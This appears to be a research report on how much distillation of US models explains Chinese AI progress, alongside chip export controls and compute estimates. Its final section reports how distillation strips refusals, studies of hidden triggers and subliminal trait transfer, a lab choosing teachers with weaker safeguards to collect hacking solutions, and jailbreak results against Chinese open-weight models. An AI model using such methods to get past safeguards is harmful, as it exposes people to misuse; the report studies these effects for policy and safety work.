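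Over a longer period, the timing of Chinese gains does not match the timing of documented distillation well. The ECI gap fell from 26 points to 3 between September 2023 and January 2025, the largest Chinese gain in the series. The agencies date the organised campaigns from "at least late 2024", which is too late to explain most of that fall. The gap then grew to 9 points in 2025, as more companies began distilling. Chinese developers may have distilled US models earlier without anyone noticing, and the gap might have grown even more in 2025 without distillation.

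### The case for distillation as one aid among several

Lambert accepts that distillation can quickly improve a skill that a lab does not yet know how to train. He doubts that it is crucial to Chinese models overall, or that anyone could easily express its effect as a number of months. Using a teacher model's outputs well is itself a research problem. Judging from their published work, Chinese labs are also very good at large-scale reinforcement learning, which distillation cannot replace.

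He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude negligible and probably the work of a small team. That judgement needs updating, because Anthropic later counted 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July. But V4 Pro was out by April, so the July exchanges cannot have helped train it. DeepSeek got to within about eight months of the frontier with very little detected use of Claude, although it may have used other US models more.

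Fedasiuk also thinks distillation explains less of Chinese progress than many people in Washington would like to believe. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and describes Moonshot's early-2026 work on "swarms" of cooperating agents as homegrown. He supports sanctions on companies that distil through fraud, but expects that ending the practice would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress.

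### Attributed volume and model quality

If distillation were the main source of capability, the companies that distilled the most should tend to have the best models. We can check this roughly by comparing Anthropic's counts with Epoch's scores.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude reported in February 2026 | Exchanges per day in the summer 2026 counts | Best ECI score by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
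| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 250,000 | 151.6 (Kimi K2.6) |
| Alibaba | none reported | 1.6 million | 150.2 (Qwen 3.6 Max preview) |
| Zhipu | none reported | 200,000 | 149.9 (GLM-5.1) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 860,000 | 146.5 (V3.2, from December 2025) |

The volume of distillation attributed to a lab has no clear relationship to the strength of its models. Alibaba sent more than six times as many requests a day as Moonshot that summer, yet Moonshot released the strongest Chinese model, K3. MiniMax had by far the largest count in February, but scaling01 did not include it among the Chinese flagships that K3 had overtaken. Zhipu's attributed volume was among the smallest, yet it made GLM-5.2, which CAISI considered probably the best open-weight model of its time.

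Still, this is weak evidence against a large effect. The table covers only four companies and one US provider, and Anthropic can count only what it detects. A company marked "none reported" may still have distilled Claude models, as the US agencies say Alibaba was doing in late 2025. Companies may also distil more because they are behind. The comparison does count against the agencies' inference that a campaign is important because it is large, since extra answers probably add little beyond some point.

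### What the published methods account for

DeepSeek's R1 paper contains the clearest evidence that a Chinese lab could produce strong reasoning without copying it from another model. Before making R1, the team trained V3's base model by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples from a teacher model. Its score on the AIME math competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. The base model's web training data included some ChatGPT answers, but the improvement came from the model's own trial and error.

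Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, much more speculatively, that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, or about 16 times as much. Yet K2 Thinking scored 145.6 on the ECI, less than 5 points below GPT-5. Someone who believes distillation has a large effect could reasonably argue that it helped make up for the difference in compute.

OpenAI's own open-weight model suggests that a strong teacher is not enough to explain K2 Thinking's performance. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than Moonshot used for K2 Thinking, and could use its best private models as teachers, with complete reasoning traces. Yet gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, about 5 points below K2 Thinking. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which released its model three months earlier, made it much smaller and had little reason to give away its best methods. But Moonshot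 had worse access to OpenAI's models than OpenAI did, so it must have done something else well.

Model design may explain some of the progress that distillation doesn't. A language model keeps intermediate results for every token it has read, and in long tasks these can fill a chip's memory. Moonshot says K3's design cuts this memory use by up to 75% (Cross, 2026, *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index*). A lab with few chips could then run more attempts at once during reinforcement learning. Moonshot could not have copied such a design from Claude's answers, because they don't reveal how Claude is designed.

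Published methods do not show how much distilled data went into recent models, because Chinese laboratories disclose far more about their designs than about their fine-tuning data. Distillation has also become harder to separate from engineering. Anthropic found Alibaba's staff using Claude to develop training infrastructure, so some of the engineering that sceptics credit to Chinese laboratories in 2026 may have been partly Claude's work. Stricter limits on Claude's reasoning would not end this use of Claude.

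### The delay of GLM-5.5

The closest thing so far to an experiment came in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI made their models' reasoning much harder to extract and the amount that distillers collected from Claude fell sharply. If Chinese laboratories depended on this material, their next models should have been weaker as a result.

Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites two people familiar with the matter who said the model was behind schedule. One of them said this was partly because of better safeguards against distillation. A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had also slowed that company's work.

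These accounts carry some weight because they come from people close to the laboratories rather than from the US companies whose defences they credit. But only one unnamed person linked GLM-5.5's delay to distillation, and only "partly". The model is also about four times the size of its predecessor, and developers often miss deadlines with much larger models.

The delay attributed to the safeguards was also short. Zhipu still hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, at most two months late. The model will now probably slip into 2027 because of new US limits on overseas computing, which took effect on 19 November and also threaten Moonshot's next model. The distillation defences are therefore known to have caused only part of a delay of weeks, while Chhabra's estimate implies that distillation was worth at least several months.

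Zhipu also kept releasing models, including GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and said that a new design let the new model match others three or four times as large. If that is right, engineering made up for at least some of what Zhipu had lost. But GLM-5.4 cannot be counted as a model made without distillation, because Zhipu could still use everything it had collected before the defences improved. The US agencies say that by mid-2026 this included billions of tokens from GPT-5.5.

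Distillers could also respond to the defences by switching to other companies' models. Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models instead, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot evidently thinks distillation is worth the trouble. But if substitutes are nearly as good, closing off any one company's models will have only a small effect, however useful distillation is in general.

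On this evidence, the agencies' term "critical core" overstates the role of distillation, because the gap narrowed greatly before 2025 and GLM-5.5 was delayed only briefly. Lambert's view that distillation is not crucial seems to understate its role somewhat in 2026, because distillation volumes have grown more than tenfold since he wrote and people close to two leading laboratories say that losing access has slowed those laboratories. Fedasiuk's "slow, not stop" fits the evidence best. Losing access probably delays each model by weeks or a few months, but that estimate could change quickly, because the defences were less than three months old when Reuters reported the delays.

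### What would settle the question

If the defences hold, the gap in 2027 will help show how much of Chinese progress distillation explains. At the recent rate of progress, Chhabra's lead of 12 to 18 months would be about 14 to 21 points on the ECI. If distillation is only one aid among several, the gap should stay closer to the 5 to 9 points where it has mostly been since late 2025. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in late November of a gap of up to nine months, which would be barely longer than the eight months CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, before the new defences existed.

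A wider gap would not by itself show that distillation had mattered, because the limits on overseas computing began in the same autumn. Comparing laboratories could help separate the two causes. Moonshot rents computing power abroad to train its models, while Zhipu has partly opened its own data centre with Chinese chips. If the main problem is a shortage of computing power, Moonshot should slow down more than Zhipu. If it is a shortage of answers from teacher models, Alibaba, which collected the most, should slow down too. In that case, Chinese models should also fall behind more in mathematics, where the useful reasoning is now hidden, than in programming, where a customer can still see what Claude does.

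A controlled training experiment would be better evidence. A researcher could take three copies of one base model and fine-tune the first on ordinary data, the second on the same data plus Claude's outputs, and the third on the same data plus outputs from the best open-weight teacher. All three would then get the same reinforcement learning and take private tests. The third copy matters because a laboratory that loses access to Claude will use another teacher. If the second copy scored 3 points higher than the third on the ECI, access to Claude would be worth about two and a half months of progress.

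Chinese laboratories could run this experiment with their own data, but have little reason to publish the result. Anthropic could come close, since it has records of the exchanges it attributes to each company and can download Chinese base models. Its October comparison of students trained on full and summarised reasoning was half of this experiment, but the published scores did not include a student trained without Claude. A single run would also miss any advantage that builds up when a laboratory uses one distilled model to write training data for the next.

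## What control of chips still limits

Soon after announcing Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it was short of chips, as Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. The company had a model close to the best American ones but could not serve everyone who wanted to pay for it, and training on more answers from Claude would not have eased the chip shortage.

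### Work that still needs chips

Pretraining is the largest single job. A developer can skip it by downloading a base model, but only up to the level of the best one that somebody has published. Moonshot can't download a better base model than its own, because American companies keep theirs closed. It has not said how much text K3 learned from. If the figure was 30 trillion tokens, K3's 104 billion active parameters imply:

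6 × 104 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Pretraining the model would take about 13 million H100-hours if the chips run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, or about eight weeks on 10,000 H100s. Fine-tuning the same model on a trillion tokens of distilled text would take one-thirtieth as much compute.

Reinforcement learning needs chips because the model has to generate its own attempts at each task. Suppose a developer has 500,000 programming tasks and the model tries each one 16 times, using 100,000 tokens per attempt. That comes to 800 billion tokens. In early 2025, DeepSeek's service generated 168 billion tokens a day on about 1,800 H800 chips. At that rate, the same machines would need almost five days to generate the attempts with R1, and about two weeks with a model that has as many active parameters as K3. The developer also has to update the weights, and will probably want to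 go through the tasks more than once.

Experiments use a lot of compute too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and development, including training. With a million H100s, a laboratory could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. Another company's model can't replace these experiments, because its answers don't reveal its design. Designs that work in a small model can fail in a large one, so a laboratory with few chips has to commit to a big training run after testing fewer ideas at a realistic size.

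Serving customers competes with all this for the same machines. When demand jumps, a company with a fixed number of chips has to take some from research or turn customers away, as Moonshot did. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, the company was mainly looking for inference capacity in Europe, although it also asked about training clusters.

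AI agents raise the demand further because they can work all day. DeepSeek's 1,800 chips generated about 1.9 million tokens a second, enough for 39,000 agents running continuously at 50 tokens a second each. A million such agents would need about 46,000 chips with R1 and about 130,000 with a model as demanding as K3. China as a whole has that many chips, but few of its companies do. A developer can instead pay for Claude or GPT agents, as Alibaba's engineers have done on a modest scale, but an American provider would notice a million agents much more easily than a few hundred.

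### American and Chinese compute

Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power. Epoch AI has published estimates for the largest American owners and for smuggling into China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* covers China's total.

| Holder | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together | about 14 million |
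| Google alone | about 5 million |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million |
| China, from the supply of chips | 2.7 million |
| China, from the demand for computing | 2.8 million |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |

The 14 million figure is calculated as 71% of the world's total, the share the five companies own. The total is about 20 million, based on Epoch AI's statement that Google's 5 million are roughly a quarter of it. OpenAI rents from some of these companies, so its row overlaps with theirs.

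By these estimates, Google alone has nearly twice as much AI compute as China. Two ChinaTalk analysts calculated their totals for China separately, one by counting chips and the other by estimating how much compute Chinese companies need. The second analyst called the demand method less precise and warned that both estimates might be wrong in ways that cancel out.

The smuggling estimate is also very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median of about a third of China's total compute, but the top of its range is more than five times the bottom. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing over 1.5 gigawatts had reached China. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents draw 1.9 gigawatts, so at the same ratio China would have received about 1.3 million. That is twice Epoch's median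 but within its range, and the SemiAnalysis figure covers most of an additional year.

Nanos and colleagues support their figure with trade statistics, which they call infallible. China's records show 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan's records do. But much of that difference arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was first shipped. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may export. Prices are better evidence, since servers that went through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, about as much as a server full of AI chips.

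American companies are also adding compute quickly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, and the five big owners' share of the world total rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. Alibaba's capital spending in the third quarter was 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion), up 60% from a year earlier. At that pace it would spend about $30 billion a year, less than a twentieth of the American companies' expected total.

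However, national totals overstate how much compute an American laboratory can use. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute is not used for frontier AI. China's total is likewise split among several laboratories and many ordinary businesses.

### How a shortage of compute becomes a lag in months

A toy model helps to connect these ratios with the capability gap. It uses effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor g each year and the follower always has 1/r as much. The follower today then matches the leader of L years ago, where:

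gᴸ = r, so L = ln(r) / ln(g)

If the leader quadruples its computing each year and better algorithms triple what it gets from each chip, its effective compute grows 12-fold a year (g = 12). A follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute (r = 10) is about 11 months behind. If distillation helps the follower as much as tripling its compute would, r falls to 3.3 and the lag falls to about 6 months.

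OpenAI's actual growth in 2025 was a factor of 4.4. If we still assume that algorithms improve threefold, g becomes 13.2. The right value of r is less obvious. The five big American owners have about 5 times as much compute as China, while Epoch's estimates for GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking suggest that OpenAI used about 16 times as much compute as Moonshot on a single model.

| Assumptions | g | r | Lag without distillation | Lag if distillation triples effective compute |
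|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 12 | 10 | 11 months | 6 months |
| Current growth, national totals | 13.2 | 5 | 7 to 8 months | 2 to 3 months |
| Current growth, single models | 13.2 | 16 | 13 months | 8 months |
| Leader only doubles its computing each year | 6 | 10 | 15 months | 8 months |
| Follower adds no chips for a year | 13.2 | 44 | 18 months | 13 months |

The measured lags, mostly between four and eight months, fit more than one of these rows. A ratio of 5 without distillation gives nearly the same lag as a ratio of 16 with it. So even if the model is right, we can't tell from the lag how much distillation helps without also knowing how much compute each laboratory used.

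The model can be used to convert other people's estimates into effective compute, though. Seth reported that Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra blamed distillation for shortening the US lead by six to nine months. With g at 13.2, that would make distillation equivalent to a 3.6- to 6.9-fold increase in effective compute. If losing access to American models sets back a Chinese laboratory by only one to three months, the factor is between 1.2 and 1.9. A factor of 3 is therefore closer to Anthropic's view of distillation than to the evidence from autumn 2026.

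Several assumptions behind the formula are doubtful:

- The follower's share of the compute stays the same. The last row shows what happens otherwise. If the leader multiplies its chips by 4.4 while the follower adds none, one year adds about 7 months to the lag.
- The follower learns about better algorithms as soon as the leader does. American laboratories now publish few of theirs, which makes the true r larger than a count of chips suggests. Chinese efficiency gains make it smaller.
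- Equal effective compute gives equal capability in everything. Chinese laboratories have concentrated on some skills, and K3 is much closer to the frontier in web programming than in hacking.
- Distillation multiplies compute by a fixed amount. A follower that has nearly caught up has less to copy, so the factor should shrink towards 1. Without that correction, the formula would let a student with a large enough factor overtake its teacher by copying it.

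The lag in months (L) also depends on how fast the leader is improving (g). If g rises while the follower keeps the same fraction of the leader's effective compute, L falls. The lag can therefore shorten simply because American models are improving faster.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) studied a similar process in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Cheaper chips and better algorithms lower the cost of training a model to a given standard, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). They also let every developer get a better model for the money it already spends (the performance effect). The company that spends the most can therefore stay ahead even while older capabilities spread to everyone else.

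AI capabilities can spread separately through API access, published weights and industrial espionage. A better algorithm helps both the leader and the follower, but distilling the leader's model helps only the follower, because it widens access to existing capabilities without improving the leader's own models.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

For years Chinese companies could legally rent chips they were not allowed to buy. In guidance published in May, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to Alibaba over the internet. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their best models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In October the Institute for Progress, a Washington think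 tank, estimated that overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

The Commerce Department restricted this practice on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments. The politics had shifted a few days earlier, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Huang has since returned to the job.

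The department has clearer powers over exports of goods than over rented services, so the rule restricts chip shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*.

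The rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing one cluster among several buildings. The rule also applies if the operator bought its chips for American customers and later rents them to Chinese ones. Operators that already provide more than the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat gives Washington strong leverage over operators that want next year's chips, but weaker leverage over those that already have all the chips they need.

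The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American-owned buyers. Sellers and data centres have to check who owns their customers, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The administration had declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule since May 2025, and the same document formally removed most of it, including the export classification used to control model weights.

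A Chinese company can still do a fair amount of training below the threshold. In a year, 750 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train Kimi K2 Thinking twice. Training K3 would take two years, assuming it used 30 trillion tokens, and training GPT-5 would take about seven. Fine-tuning a model of K3's size on a trillion tokens of distilled text would take less than a month. The rule therefore restricts frontier training runs much more than it restricts distillation.

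Control of chips limits serving customers less than it limits pretraining. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres, provided that none of the centres had other large Chinese customers. That arrangement would be nearly useless for pretraining, which requires the chips to exchange results constantly, but each site could answer users' requests on its own. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move their training home and run inference abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

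The export rules leave a larger gap inside the United States. A chip that never leaves the country is not an export, and Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. Carnegie thinks some probably do this already, but that most prefer other countries because US agencies can more easily monitor what happens on US soil. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend the export rules directly to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

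### Moonshot after the rule

Moonshot had been planning to use more overseas compute. It wanted its next model, Kimi K4, to be significantly larger than K3 and was looking for more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to train it, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026). In the week of the new rule, it gave up a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, two people told The Information (*China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*).

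In late November, renting an Nvidia B300, a Blackwell chip, cost $7.19 an hour. At that price, $150 million would rent about 2,400 chips for a year, at least seven times the rule's threshold. A long contract would normally be cheaper per chip, so the same money would rent more.

Moonshot has been releasing a major model about every six months. People familiar with the company told Reuters that the gap could grow to twelve months or longer if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing, The Business Times reported. Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027.

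A longer interval between releases matters because a model falls further behind the frontier every month until its replacement arrives. K3 was four to five months behind on Epoch's index when it came out. On a six-month schedule, it would have been ten or eleven months behind when K4 replaced it, but on a twelve-month schedule it will be sixteen or seventeen. Other Chinese laboratories may release something better in the meantime, so these figures describe Moonshot's lag rather than China's.

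The condition behind the forecast may not hold, since Moonshot could win a licence, rent below the threshold or find Chinese chips. The sources are also anonymous. But the deal has already been cancelled, and other companies report the same pressure. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. Alibaba told investors that it might have to change some plans for data centres abroad. Nvidia has also stopped shipping the H200, which the US government had agreed to let it sell to China, so Chinese companies lost a legal way to buy chips at about the same time as they lost much of their rented supply.

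SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some operators in Southeast Asia are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and others have approached American customers to replace their Chinese customers. The price of renting a B300 fell 7% between the end of October and late November. If the rule caused that fall, it made compute slightly cheaper for everybody else while reducing the amount China had.

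### Whether distillation makes the controls pointless

Kimi K3 is the best example for the view that denying a company chips achieves little if it can copy a frontier model's skills for the price of some API calls. Moonshot built the model in China, which has perhaps a seventh of the world's AI compute, and came within months of the American frontier. US officials say Moonshot copied an American model to do so.

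But K3 is a poor test of what a laboratory can do without chips. According to The Information, as cited by Cornelißen, Nvidia chips in overseas data centres were crucial to its development. Smuggling may also have supplied a third of the compute inside China. Chinese laboratories therefore had more chips than the controls intended, which accounts for much of the apparent evidence that chips don't matter. Moonshot also sought $150 million worth of Blackwells, which it would have had no reason to do if distilled answers could replace chips.

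The argument is stronger for narrow skills and small models. A developer can train a good 32-billion-parameter student model with less than $2,000 of computing, and no plausible limit on chips will prevent that. Controls on large clusters therefore do not help a government whose main worry is a specific skill that fits in a small model.

In its February 2026 post on distillation, Anthropic argued that extracting capabilities at scale requires advanced chips, so distillation strengthens rather than weakens the case for controlling them. This is weak as a claim about the extraction itself, because the teacher's owner runs the chips that generate the answers, and the student's developer can train on a trillion tokens of those answers with fewer chips than the November rule allows.

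Anthropic's argument applies better to the training before and after extraction than to the extraction itself. A laboratory with a better base model gains more from the same text, as DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models showed, and pretraining that base model takes many chips. If the laboratory wants to improve on what it copied, it needs more chips for reinforcement learning. Cutting off chips would therefore also reduce what a laboratory gains from distillation.

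The toy model supports neither side. In it, halving the follower's chips adds ln(2) / ln(13.2) years to the lag, a little over three months, whether distillation is worth a factor of 1 or 6. Distillation shortens the lag but doesn't change how much the next chip restriction adds to it. Anthropic would be right if distilled text were worth more to laboratories with more compute, as the DeepSeek result suggests. For the sceptics to be right, a laboratory would always have to be able to copy a new American model within a few months, however few chips it had, and nobody has seen that happen with a frontier model. The laboratories that have come closest, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu, all have large amounts of compute, except by the standard of their American competitors.

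Another objection, largely unrelated to distillation, is that the controls eventually weaken themselves because scarcity forces Chinese laboratories to become more efficient and guarantees customers for Chinese chips.

Moonshot's and Zhipu's new designs are fairly good evidence that chip controls push Chinese laboratories to make their models more efficient. Some of this work would have happened anyway, since American companies also want cheaper models, but a laboratory that can't buy more chips has a stronger reason to pursue efficiency. Chinese laboratories also publish many of their designs, so American companies can adopt them and apply them to far more chips, which is the performance effect that Pilz, Heim and Brown described. Chinese efficiency gains therefore help China catch up mainly while they stay secret, and a laboratory that releases its weights can't keep its model's design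 secret.

Chinese chips are harder to judge. In September Alibaba introduced its Zhenwu V900, which its chief executive called the most powerful AI chip in China, and K3 can run on Chinese hardware. But running a finished model is easier than training one across thousands of chips. As late as November 2026, Chinese companies were renting Nvidia chips in other countries. James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, says these companies still depend heavily on Nvidia's best products.

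The November rule has sharpened the trade-off. While Alibaba could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, it had less need to train on its own chips, and its engineers had less reason to fix the problems that come with new hardware. Now slower Chinese chips can sell because faster American ones are unavailable, and the revenue can pay for better designs. Building a chip industry on that revenue will take years, but the loss of rented chips is already affecting the models Moonshot and Tencent plan to release next.

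## What happens to safeguards and compute thresholds

Chip controls can delay a powerful model, but they don't affect whether its developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests. Distillation and open weights can both transfer a model's abilities without the safeguards its original developer built. They also cause problems for laws that require safety testing based on a model's training compute.

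### Why a student can learn a skill without the refusals

A company such as Anthropic protects a closed model such as Claude by training it to refuse some requests, running classifiers that check requests and answers, and banning accounts it catches misusing the model. The classifiers and monitoring are separate systems on the company's servers, so a student model trained on Claude's answers does not acquire them.

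A student model could learn refusals, since they are text, but a distiller mostly asks about the skills it wants to copy and so sees few of them. It will probably discard these, because a refusal is useless to someone collecting programming solutions. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that illicitly distilled models were unlikely to keep the original safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum has given a similar warning.

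Distillation can even weaken refusals that the student already had. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small models on about 15,000 harmless instructions. Each student learned from a larger model in its own family, and the developers had already trained all the models to refuse harmful requests. For comparison, the team also fine-tuned the small models on the same data without a teacher. The table shows the test on which each distilled student worsened most.

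| Student and test | Harmful requests that succeeded before | After distillation | After fine-tuning without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

For Gemma and Qwen, fine-tuning without a teacher did about as much damage as training with one, so further training of any kind seems to cause much of the damage. The data's format also mattered. When the data lacked the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, the Gemma student's figure rose only to 19.2%.

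Training on refusals doesn't reliably help either. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that student models became less safe after training on safe refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, even though only 3.1% of attempts to get around o1-mini's own safeguards succeeded. One likely reason is that the students copied the wording of the refusals without the reasoning that o1-mini used to decide when to refuse.

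Rare behaviours are also hard to copy through text. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) planted a hidden trigger in teacher models that made them refuse almost every time it appeared. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this, while those trained on the teachers' full probabilities could inherit substantially more. Refusals to discuss nerve agents are similarly rare and depend on the subject, so they would probably transfer poorly through a closed model's API.

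Distillation can also pass broader habits to a student model. *Imprinting* (2026) tested students on situations in which a business goal conflicts with human welfare, and found that distillation had shifted their choices. Fine-tuning the students afterwards on safe examples made them less likely to avoid harm, while preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, made them more likely to avoid it. A developer can therefore rebuild some safeguards after distillation, but it has to test whether the repair worked.

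### Zhipu and the copying of hacking skills

Anthropic's main example involving a dangerous skill is a campaign it says Zhipu ran shortly before releasing GLM 5.3. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers used public datasets of software flaws to write capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver must break into a system. They wanted to train on a leading US model's solutions to these challenges.

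Zhipu gave up on Fable because of its safeguards, so a teacher's refusals can also keep dangerous skills out of a distiller's training data. But Zhipu's staff chose the next two models they tried specifically because they judged their safeguards to be weaker. Refusals therefore protect a dangerous skill only as well as the safeguards on the least guarded model that has it.

Anthropic also found in its own research that a distilled model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the collected answers contained little about either subject. Its September report gives no figures for this effect. The effect is plausible for hacking, which relies heavily on general programming and reasoning, but less clear for biology, which also requires specialised facts. Tang and Yang found in experiments that distillation passes on skills much better than facts.

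### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger way for a teacher model to pass a trait to a student, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct the teacher to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They delete every answer containing anything else and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than before, although the training data never mentioned them.

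The usual explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. Let d be the small change in weights that turned the shared model into the teacher, and let J be the matrix of how strongly each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by:

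Δ = η JᵀJd

Here η is the step size. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is d · Δ = η |Jd|², which is never negative, so the student tends to move towards the teacher's weights whatever the text is about. This argument does not apply if the two models start from unrelated weights, and learning the same numbers may then change the student in some other way.

Experiments mostly agree that a shared base matters:

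- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers and the Llama student in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000.
- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo, an American open model, in either direction.
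- In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the hidden trait was a skill. A Qwen model trained to count letters answered 11,000 general instructions, and a student with the same base got better at counting letters. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

However, transfer doesn't strictly require a shared base. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found some transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and designs, sometimes in only one direction.

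The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained a small add-on to the weights (a common method called LoRA), and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It depended too on the model's standing instructions. One student model named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers under the instructions used in training and in 12.9% with no instructions.

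Claude and GPT have different base models from Qwen, Kimi and GLM, so a hidden tendency in an American model, good or bad, is unlikely to pass strongly to a Chinese one through unrelated text. Subliminal learning is a greater concern among open models, because many are derived from Qwen. If one team trains its copy of a Qwen model on the outputs of another team's copy, the first copy could pick up a trait that nobody would find by inspecting those outputs.

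### Misuse tests of Chinese open-weight models

The US and UK governments' testers have examined how readily three Chinese models help with dangerous requests.

| Model | What the testers asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose | Refused most, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks |
| GLM-5.2 | 10 long tasks developing attacks on software flaws | Never refused |
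| GLM-5.2 | Sensitive biology questions | Answered more often than US models but less often than other Chinese models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 hacking tasks | Refused occasionally; a few repeated attempts got past this |
| Kimi K3 | Developing attacks and breaking into a simulated network | Safeguards did not stop it |

CAISI ran the GLM-5.2 tests, and the DeepSeek result comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The two institutes tested K3 together.

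GLM-5.2 seems to refuse mainly when a user states a harmful intention. It refused requests that described a crime, but it worked through technical tasks that would be just as useful to a criminal who didn't mention the purpose. Refusing all such tasks would also hinder security staff, who develop attacks to test their own systems. The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

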